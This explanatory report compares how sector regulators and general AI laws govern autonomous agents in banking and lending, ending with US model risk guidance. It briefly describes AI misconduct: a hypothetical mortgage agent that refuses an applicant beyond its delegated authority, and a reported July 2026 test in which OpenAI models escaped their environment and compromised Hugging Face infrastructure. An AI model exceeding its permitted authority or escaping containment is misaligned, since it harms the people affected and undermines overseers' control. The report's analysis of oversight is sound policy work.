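# Sector regulators and general AI law in the governance of autonomous agents

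## AI agents and the two ways of regulating them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Banks, brokers, mortgage lenders and health providers have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, such as checking documents, answering customers and, in a few firms, approving transactions. Two sets of rules apply to these firms. Sector regulators each oversee one industry under that industry's own laws, and they apply their existing expectations to whatever technology a firm uses. General AI laws, also called horizontal laws, govern AI systems or automated decisions across industries. An agent that approves mortgages can fall under both.

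### What makes a system an agent

A lender's scoring model takes an application and returns a number, and a language model that drafts letters returns text. In both cases a loan officer or another program has to act on the output before anything happens to the applicant. An agent can itself fetch the credit file, request a missing pay slip, compare the application with the lender's criteria and send the letter.

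The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the usual parts of such a system: a model that does the reasoning, instructions that set the agent's role and limits, a memory of earlier interactions, some ability to plan a series of steps, and tools to carry them out. Memory matters because a mistake stored in one case can affect what the agent does in another.

An agent differs from ordinary business software mainly in when its steps are decided. A programmer fixes the steps of a payroll program in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent as using a language model to choose each step during the task, so two runs of the same task may follow different paths. The steps also affect one another. In the paper's example, a financial analyst's agent queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. A confidential figure retrieved in the first step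 could leave the firm in the email, even though each step looked harmless. A firm that tests an agent before use therefore sees only some of the paths it will later take.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) give five traits of AI agents in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan according to the results. They consider the use of outside software the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. In their account, agents vary in independence, from those that need a person's confirmation for every action to those that need none.

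There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Agentic AI*, an article from the laboratory of the French data protection authority, Darous (2026) notes that a February 2026 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found around ten. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, describes agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) as systems that complete tasks on a user's behalf and can plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming".

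That last phrase does not quite fit the best official count of agents in use, which includes agents that act within preset rules. The count comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator for finance. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. The same share used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time.

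Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents for trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. So an agent that approves mortgages is still unusual, at least in Britain. Firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI are probably keener on it than most, so the 80% may overstate adoption across the industry.

Other surveys give very different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The gap between 93% and 2% probably reflects what each survey counted as autonomy more than any difference between the firms. The FCA expects AI to become more autonomous. Its Mills Review of June 2026, which Banking Dive also covers, describes a shift in which AI "moves from recommending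 to acting". The review adds that some firms may let customers' agents or other companies' systems start work inside the firms' own systems.

### Authority and the record of its use

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, starts from the older meaning of "agent", someone with authority to act for a person or an organisation. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for. Delegated authority is the set of actions the principal has permitted the agent to take, with their limits. These terms apply fairly well to software, but Ruppert points out that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A junior loan officer with permission to approve small loans will probably guess that this doesn't cover refusing them, and ask. A firm cannot count on an AI agent to do the same, so it has to state the limit explicitly or build it into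 the agent's tools.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access controls cover only the data. For example, a lender might let an agent use its email system only to ask applicants for documents. The agent could still send any letter, including a refusal, because nothing in the email system distinguishes the letters it is permitted to send from those it is not.

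FINRA calls this risk "Scope and Authority", meaning that an agent may act beyond what the user allowed or intended. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), comes closest to the idea of delegated authority in a white paper it published with banks and technology companies in July 2026. The paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), proposes ways to keep agents within "pre-defined mandates, policies and risk boundaries", in the words of Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*.

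Limits on an agent are of little use if nobody can later find out whether it kept to them. Action lineage is a record that links each of an agent's actions to the instruction, permission, data, tools and other agents that led to it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues point out in *AgentTrails* that developers typically log an agent's steps in order of time, which hides how the steps depend on one another. Such a log might show that an income figure arrived at 10:02 and a letter went out at 10:03, but not whether the letter relied on the figure. If the agent were handling many applications at once, there would be hundreds of entries between the two.

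Several writers have proposed ways to record the dependence itself. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, use "execution lineage" for a way of running AI work as a graph in which one-way links join each piece of work to the pieces it depends on and never form a loop. Darapaneni and colleagues use "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from the source data through inference and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. They call this their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy.

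"Action lineage" is also a practitioners' term, and no regulator appears to have adopted it. FINRA uses the term "auditability" and suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. The SAFR framework covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when human oversight begins and what the firm records about consequential decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore. The wording matters in practice because a firm could track every action in a plain log without having lineage.

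### Regulating the firm and regulating the system

A sector regulator's power usually starts with permission to do business. A bank needs a charter or licence, and an American broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA. Once admitted, the firm must open its books to examiners, who read its policies, sample its files and question its staff. Between examinations, the regulator publishes guidance on what it expects. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can fine it, restrict its business or, in serious cases, withdraw its permission to operate. These measures apply to the firm because software can't hold a licence or be fined. Health is a partial exception, because regulators there also authorise some products, such as medical devices, before anyone may sell them.

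Existing sector rules can cover an agent without a special law. FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, and its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business, including any part of the business that an agent carries out. Much of a sector regulator's knowledge comes from continuing contact with firms. FINRA's annual report brings together findings from examinations, surveillance and enforcement, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (2025). The Bank of England has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and plans to raise it in its regular dialogue with firms, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*. A software vendor without its own licence may have no such contact, in which case the regulator may be able to reach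 it only through the firms that buy its product.

A general AI law attaches duties to the system or to the decision, whatever the industry. The EU AI Act attaches them to the system and divides them between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The Act does not define "agent", but Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy".

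How strict the duties are depends mainly on what the system is for. In the table of common agents, a customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds has to meet the Act's transparency requirements. If a company uses the same agent in credit decisions, it becomes a high-risk system, which means the Act lists that use as one that carries its strictest duties. The language model inside the agent may fall under separate rules that bind the model's developer, which is often a different company.

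Colorado's 2026 law covers technology used to make or materially influence decisions about people, which it calls automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It can apply to both a lender and an employer, even though the lender has a sector regulator and the employer may have a different one or none.

### How each instrument binds

Requirements for agents come in four legal forms.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
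|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope | The penalties or lawsuits that the statute allows |
| Rule | A regulator, using powers that rest on a statute | The firms or people whom those powers cover | Enforcement by the regulator, and sometimes lawsuits |
| Guidance | A regulator or other public body | Usually nobody, by itself | Criticism from examiners, or action under the rule that the guidance explains |
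| Contract condition | The parties to a contract, or the stronger of them | The parties | Contract remedies, such as compensation or the end of the relationship |

Guidance is the hardest of these to classify. Ruppert's post includes a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and doesn't relieve firms of existing ones. In its report, FINRA says only that firms developing agents "may wish to consider" whether the agents raise new supervisory questions. But Rule 3110 is binding, so a firm that ignored every suggestion would still have to show that its supervision was reasonable, and an examiner could check that supervision against the suggestions.

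Some official texts have even less legal force. The US Treasury's AI Lexicon is an optional glossary that does not control how anyone interprets a law or a private contract. Even so, the law firm ZwillGen tells clients to expect others to cite it as support for what counts as reasonable AI governance. Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. Organisations there remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, so a firm does not escape liability by declining to follow the framework.

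Contract conditions can be stricter in practice than anything a regulator publishes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, set conditions for all seller/servicers, the companies approved to sell them loans or to collect payments on loans they hold. No law forces a lender to accept those conditions, but a lender that breaks them may have to buy loans back or may lose the right to sell more. Contracts also let a lender impose duties on a technology vendor that no financial regulator licenses.

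### A mortgage refused in error

Suppose a lender lets an agent approve mortgages up to $400,000. The agent has no authority to refuse anyone and must refer any application it does not approve to a loan officer. An applicant who earns $86,000 a year asks to borrow $390,000.

The lender's agent asks an outside vendor's agent to verify the applicant's income. The vendor's agent swaps the first two digits and returns $68,000 instead of $86,000. This error raises the ratio of the loan to the applicant's yearly income from about 4.5 to about 5.7. The lender's agent sends the applicant a refusal.

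The lender's agent has exceeded its delegated authority. A false figure has also passed from one company's agent to another's and been used in a decision about a person. The lender cannot trace the figure unless it has kept action lineage.

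## Three views on who should write the rules

When a lender wrongly refuses a mortgage because a vendor's agent supplied the wrong income figure, the lender has to answer to a regulator, but the vendor may have to answer only to the lender. Some people would still leave the rules to sector regulators, who can press the lender to choose and check its vendors more carefully. Others want a general AI law to take the lead, so that the vendor has duties of its own. A third group would set a baseline of general duties and let each industry's regulator build on it.

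The disagreement is older than AI agents, and for several years it was described as one between horizontal and vertical regulation. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025) treats the EU AI Act as horizontal and China's rules for algorithms as vertical, although China was already moving towards broader rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2021 that regulators had to treat AI's general properties consistently while attending to individual uses. Brookings' *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* preferred a dedicated AI agency over "bolting it on to existing authority".

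### Sector regulators in the lead

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal body to write AI rules and rely instead on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards. It also recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. These are legislative proposals, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, so they are not binding unless Congress enacts them.

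Other governments also govern AI by sector. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 101 relevant laws, guidelines and similar texts across twenty jurisdictions, including Britain, India and Brazil, and 25 of them governed a single sector. Those 25 came from ten of the jurisdictions, while the other ten relied on general texts alone.

The argument starts from the claim that harm depends on how an agent is used. An agent that misreads one document in a hundred may be fit to sort a bank's post but not to refuse mortgages, and deciding where the line falls takes some knowledge of lending. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) points out that agencies already employ people with that knowledge, but adds that some older rules may not fit today's technology. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize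 Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, as a success. Congress passed it long before hospitals widely used algorithms, and it still governs how their AI tools handle patient data.

The next premise is that existing duties bind a company whatever tool it uses. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz illustrates this with a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with one, and lawmakers see no need for special rules on how hammers are made. The firm invests in AI companies, which would bear the cost of rules on development. The comparison also suits agents less well than earlier software, because an agent can choose its next action.

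Regulators make the same point. Four British regulators coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) records their agreement that agents fall within existing regimes. The FCA, for instance, has no requirements specific to agents, but a firm whose agent triages insurance claims or gives financial advice may have to show how it meets the Consumer Duty, an FCA rule that requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers.

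The White House goes beyond this premise and says states should not unduly burden the use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without it. That claim does not follow from the premise. Existing duties may well apply to a lender that uses an agent, but the lender may also need a new one, because an agent can go wrong in ways that a loan officer does not.

The last advantage of sector regulators is their access to firms. A bank supervisor can ask to see last Tuesday's refusals. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a response from the trade body for British banking, indicates that supervisors already expect firms to document how they reach decisions and to keep detailed audit trails. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also has expectations for model risk management, which is how banks list, test, approve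 and monitor the models they rely on. These expectations cover every model that informs a business decision, and a bank has to check a vendor's model to the same standard as its own. Authorities under a general law can also have strong inspection powers, but they don't usually have a supervisor's routine contact with firms.

UK Finance, which represents 300 firms, takes a cautious sector-led position in its response to a DRCF call for views. It supports the FCA's choice not to write new rules for AI and says that "in principle" agents need no different treatment. But it concedes that nobody wrote the existing rules with agents in mind, and it says its members don't know who is liable when one agent's error spreads through a chain of others. They are also unsure how much human oversight regulators expect of a system designed to work without it, or how to explain to a customer a lending decision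 that several agents produced between them.

UK Finance wants regulators to settle these points with the industry through workshops, supervised testing and short "office hour" sessions. It warns against "premature" guidance, which regulators might have to revise once they understand the technology better.

Asking for clarity but not for guidance creates some tension, because what a supervisor tells one bank in a workshop does not help a smaller lender that wasn't there, or an applicant who wants to know what the bank owed her. UK Finance partly addresses this by asking regulators to share what they learn from testing, and it accepts that guidance on acceptable levels of risk may be useful later. It is more willing to change rules that hold agents back. For example, it sees merit in revising now the rule that payment firms must authenticate customers with strong checks, which limits how far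 an agent can make several purchases for one person.

The most serious objection concerns agents with no regulated firm behind them. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes a legal analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO, who found significant gaps in all four scenarios they examined. In one, an assistant manages a person's purchases and investments against that person's interests. Sector rules tended to protect people fully or not at all. For example, British rules treat an assistant as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so an assistant sold for "wellbeing" will probably escape them. The two organisations concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection", according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

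Sector regulators may also lack capacity. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) accepts that regulators can adapt rules to the harms of their sector, but only if they have suitable authority and resources. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of British regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, judges that some have too little money and technical expertise to respond meaningfully to AI. Even in finance, a member of the trade body UK Finance reported an approval that took 18 months, and UK Finance guesses that short staffing may be part of the reason.

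Defenders of sector regulation can answer much of this. The laws that failed in the Ada Lovelace study included data protection and consumer law, which already apply across industries, so their broad scope did not prevent the failure. The study looked at assistants that people use for themselves, whereas a mortgage applicant at least has a licensed lender to complain about. A legislature can also widen a regulator's remit without writing an AI statute.

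The reply works better for agents that firms deploy than for those the public buys. UK Finance notes that language models outside financial regulation will give users detailed personal financial advice on request. It complains that this is unfair to regulated advisers, but it also leaves users without the protections that come with regulated advice.

### A general law in the lead

A single agent can do work that falls under several regulators. The DRCF imagines a large retailer whose assistant recommends goods, arranges deliveries and issues refunds. If the assistant suggests store credit or insurance, the FCA may have an interest. If it decides on its own who gets credit, data protection law may require meaningful human involvement. If it searches other retailers' websites for a substitute, it might count as a search engine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which a third regulator enforces.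 A fourth, the competition and consumer authority, may care how it handles refunds. The DRCF treats the example as a reason for regulators to cooperate, but it is an equally good reason to give the retailer one set of duties that covers the agent as a whole.

Developers are the harder problem because sector regulators generally don't license them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from UK Finance, although it runs counter to the group's general position. Its members say vendors may refuse to hand over the documents a bank needs to satisfy the PRA, and that a bank may have little leverage over a large technology company. They would like regulators to set expectations for vendors directly.

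A developer can also shape what an agent does in ways its user never sees. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer configured it to favour retailers that share revenue. The shopper is the principal and believes she has told the agent what to do, but she can't forbid a preference she doesn't know about.

An incident in July 2026 shows what a general law can add. During an internal test at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. A bank supervisor would have had no obvious reason to hear about the incident, and recent assessments suggest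 that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. The article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", however, which suggests doubt about the EU Act's reporting duty.

The third premise is that fairness requires protecting people equally from the same error. Suppose the vendor's agent that turned $86,000 into $68,000 also screens tenants for a private landlord. Someone could lose a home in either case, but the lender has an examiner and the landlord probably does not. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made this argument for the whole economy. It found significant gaps in Britain's scattered rules and called for clearer rights and new institutions to close them.

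Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), who want a general law to succeed, provide the best evidence against relying on one. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and they find problems in five areas.

- **Performance.** The Act's idea of accuracy assumes a right answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, equity and fraud prevention, and often no single answer is right.
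- **Misuse.** Developers of the most powerful models have to address malicious use, while companies that build agents on those models face only general cybersecurity duties.
- **Privacy.** The Act assumes that a company gathers data at known moments for known purposes. Agents gather it continuously and carry it from one setting to another.
- **Equity.** The main check on unfair decisions leaves out many sensitive uses, including hiring by private firms, and works as a periodic exercise.
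- **Oversight.** The Act requires a way to stop the system. Stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made.

They want to keep the Act and fill its gaps. They want the European standards bodies to deal with agents explicitly in the harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into technical detail. The most urgent matters are how a person can oversee an autonomous agent, how to manage data that an agent collects all the time, and how to judge performance on open-ended tasks. They also want the AI Office to issue guidance for model developers, including on harm that arises between agents when no single output is harmful in itself. It is currently unclear whether developers bear any responsibility for that harm.

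This partly answers the objection. A statute can set the duty and leave the detail to documents that are easier to revise, and one European standard on overseeing agents might spare a dozen sector regulators from each writing their own. But standards can only add detail to duties the statute has created, so they can't impose duties on companies the statute doesn't cover. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the companies that make an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

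The longer paper also raises more doubts about enforcement. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in six units in late 2025, and pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. So the complaint about scarce resources applies to general regulators at least as much as to sector ones. Gardhouse and colleagues end by moving away from the view that a general law should lead, urging lawmakers to look beyond refining the current texts to regulators' expertise and other areas of law, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

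A broader objection is that statutes become outdated. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress and about 1,200 in the states. In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) thinks legislation is necessary but warns that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that nobody can certify in advance how an agent will use a tool that does not exist yet, so it proposes evaluating agents continuously in real use.

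One way around this is to write the statute about companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law for the most advanced AI should regulate large developers as entities, much as American law already regulates firms in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. This would in effect apply the sector regulators' method to firms that have no sector regulator. State laws in California and New York take this approach, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that they may not cover a small company with a very capable agent.

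### A general baseline with sector rules on top

Supporters of a layered system agree with advocates of general AI law that some problems come up wherever people use agents, such as who is responsible and whether anyone can reconstruct what happened. They also agree with advocates of sector regulation that how much error, delay or variation is tolerable depends on the setting.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains most clearly how the layers would fit together. General standards "provide the scaffold", with common methods for managing risk and testing systems. A sector profile then adds measures and thresholds. For example, a profile for software that helps doctors decide on treatment would use the general testing method and add clinical measures that health authorities already recognise. A company would have to show that it had followed the method and met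 the thresholds.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of Britain's options, applies the idea to agents. It suggests that cross-cutting rules may be preferable where agents could undermine a very wide range of laws, and that the government might go as far as a single legal framework for accountability and criminal liability. Where agents disturb only a particular economic activity, a sector response may be enough. By this test, liability for an agent's actions would belong in the baseline because the question comes up for lenders and landlords alike, while the rule on who may refuse a mortgage would not, because it concerns only lending.

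In the mortgage example, the baseline might require both the lender and the vendor to record what their agents exchanged. The mortgage regulator would then decide whether an income figure from an outside agent needs a second check before anyone relies on it to refuse a loan. Neither layer could replace the other very well, because a mortgage regulator may have no power over the vendor, and it would be hard to specify in a general statute which figures in a loan file need a second check.

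Proposals differ in what they mean by a baseline. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, also proposes two layers in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. An industry-backed organisation under federal oversight would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits, while the government would adapt existing laws for widely used applications. Google develops such advanced models itself, and voluntary audits would constrain it only lightly. Singapore's approach, which pairs non-binding general frameworks with sector law, has a similar weakness. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that such frameworks create no penalties or general right of redress. A tenant would gain little from either arrangement unless binding law backed it.

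Two layers of rules can overlap or leave gaps. Overlap is already common in Europe, where Nannini and colleagues find that companies providing agents face the AI Act together with data protection, cybersecurity, online services, product liability and sector laws. Gaps are potentially worse. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, which favours layers, warns that each authority may assume the other is responsible for a particular control. For example, the handoff between agents would go unchecked if the mortgage regulator and the AI authority each assumed the other was checking it.

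The usual reply is that authorities should cooperate, and the DRCF shows that they can. But a relevant authority can easily be left out. UK Finance points out that the PRA, which supervises how British banks manage their models, is not a member. Cooperation would be more reliable if the law named the authority responsible for each control, which requires legislators to think about agents in some detail before they write the law.

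### Where the views part

Much of the dispute depends on facts about particular rules. The views differ on four questions, and the answers may vary by industry.

The DRCF says that the rules apply to agents in Britain, and Gardhouse and colleagues say that the EU's problem is mainly one of "regulatory fit" and much less one of scope. Smakman argues that strong protection often depends on a threshold that an assistant does not meet. These findings are compatible, because a rule can cover a bank's agent and miss an assistant that does nearly the same thing for a customer. The sector-led view depends on someone being able to name, for any given agent, the rule, the firm it binds and the regulator that enforces it.

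A rule that protects people from an agent's decisions does not necessarily limit the agent's authority. A duty to treat applicants fairly gives someone grounds to complain about a wrongful refusal, but it may not address whether the agent had permission to refuse. The DRCF's retailer sets its assistant's spending limits itself. Supporters of sector regulation generally accept this if an examiner can check the limits. Supporters of a general law want it to require a person who can step in, but UK Finance doubts that firms know how to do this for systems designed to run alone. The strong authentication rule for payments is unusual because it does restrict what agents can do, though it was written with fraud in mind.

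The disagreement over records is largely about who gets to use them. A supervisor can ask a bank for its audit trail, but the refused applicant usually can't. Smakman finds that British data rights entitle a person only to general information about how a company processes their data, which would not explain a particular decision. The DRCF is more hopeful and says firms should have traceable logs and explanations they can give to the people affected. In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill of September 2026, would have the government's standards institute write requirements for lists of agents and tamper-proof logs. According to Forkast, federal contractors would have to comply, but the standards would be voluntary for the rest of the private sector, so most lenders could ignore them.

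Darapaneni and colleagues think the possible gaps between authorities' powers matter more than compliance with any one regime. They describe AI regulation as concerned with "the model and its data" and would judge a firm's governance by whether it covers the stages that regulation misses. In the mortgage example, that stage is the handoff between the two agents. The lender's regulator can order the lender to reconsider the refusal, but it may have no power to make the vendor show how $86,000 became $68,000.

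## Bank and financial supervisors in the United States, Britain and Singapore

Like Britain's PRA, American bank supervisors have guidance on model risk management. A bank that applied it to the income-checking tool in the mortgage example would probably have compared the tool's figures with real pay records before relying on them. But when the supervisors revised the guidance in April 2026, they left AI agents out. Supervisors in Britain and Singapore have treated agents as covered by the expectations for other AI.

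### What model risk management asks of a bank

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the revised guidance on 17 April. The text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (usually known by its reference number, SR 26-2), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A typical example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on such estimates. It can result from bad data, a poor assumption or using a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit.

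Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, with enough information about each to understand its risks. They judge each model's importance by how much business depends on its output and what the output is used for. A model that sets lending limits across a large portfolio deserves much more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for office supplies.

Developers should begin by stating clearly what the model is for, then test whether it does that. Validation normally comes before first use and mainly involves reviewing the model's design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with actual results, such as predicted defaults with real ones. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Monitoring continues after validation because customers and markets change.

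The agencies also describe "effective challenge", critical review by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to force changes. The same principles apply to models a bank buys. Even if a vendor withholds its code or data, the bank should understand how the model works and check that it remains accurate. It should also consider how models affect one another, since several may rely on the same faulty data.

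This guidance replaced a 2011 text that the OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote jointly and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The new definition of a model drops the 2011 reference to "mathematical" theories, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the narrower definition was probably meant to cover fewer systems and to settle doubts about which tools counted.

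The agencies withdrew several related documents at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among them a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that help banks detect money laundering. Credit scoring models can still fall under the new general guidance.

### The exclusion of agents

In a footnote, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it should be relevant to a bank that uses machine learning to score loan applications.

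The guidance can therefore cover only part of the software involved in a single loan decision. Suppose a bank's agent gathers an applicant's documents, sends the figures to a conventional scoring model and acts on the score. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, so the bank would validate the score, but the guidance would not address whether the agent fetched the right figures or had permission to act on the result.

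The agencies' guidance may still cover part of the agent's behaviour indirectly. The agencies warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose creates additional risk, and they recommend further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. If developers designed a score to help loan officers, letting an agent refuse applicants based on it would arguably be a new use. The bank would then have a reason to examine the agent, but only how it uses that model.

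The exclusion has some merit. Validation works best when a model produces an estimate that the bank can later compare with an outcome, but an agent produces a series of actions and may take a different path the next time it does the same task. Detailed instructions written in early 2026 might also have become outdated quickly. But banks also have reason to want help because agents are new, and an opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves.

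The article cites a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. There can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many there are now. The insurance gaps are more relevant, because a bank that cannot insure against an agent's mistakes has to absorb the losses itself.

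A group of attorneys general has also objected to how the financial system is handling AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, writes that federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance and that the attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

### What still applies to a bank's agents

The footnote says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover, so banks are still expected to have controls for agents. A bank could validate its agents much as it validates its models, or it could rely on spending limits and human approval, since the guidance prescribes neither.

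The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or widespread, or if its business goes beyond traditional community banking. Otherwise, it can usually manage even its conventional models through its ordinary risk management.

SR 26-2 is also weaker than supervisory guidance often is, because the agencies state that failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In another footnote, they state that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Unsafe or unsound practices are, broadly, imprudent conduct that could seriously harm a bank.

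This power suits some agent failures better than others. An agent that made thousands of unauthorised payments could threaten a bank's finances, whereas one that wrongly refused a single mortgage would not, though the refusal might breach lending or consumer law. Banks that sell mortgages to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac must also meet those companies' conditions, and the banks' securities businesses answer to other supervisors.

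US bank regulators have been changing the threshold for supervisory action. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices in which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. The OCC (2026) said its accompanying changes would concentrate supervision on the most significant risks and give banks more certainty. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticizing banks, because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI.

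The disagreement matters more for agents than for most technology. If examiners can formally criticise only serious problems, they may be unable to act on an agent with poorly set limits until it has caused substantial harm. Banks would answer that a lower threshold produces many minor findings, which distract managers from the serious ones.

Supervisors can also oversee agents through vendor rules. The agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties covers a bank's business arrangements with outside companies, whether or not their products count as models, so it still applies to a vendor's agent despite the April exclusion. In September 2026 the three agencies and the credit union regulator asked for comments on a replacement (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The third-party guidance may be more useful than SR 26-2 to the lender whose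 vendor turned $86,000 into $68,000.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies excluded agents in April, they said they would issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In June, the Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and noted that such a request imposes no rules but helps agencies decide whether to act. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

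The law firm Goodwin took the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. Its *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) also describes a spring OCC report that helps explain the urgency. The OCC wrote that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions". It also listed difficulties, including decisions that nobody can explain, corrupted data and validation methods that the industry is still developing.

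Three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have meanwhile privately asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, attribute this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. A bank that receives such questions learns what worries its supervisor, but a smaller bank that does not receive them learns much less than it would have from a public request.

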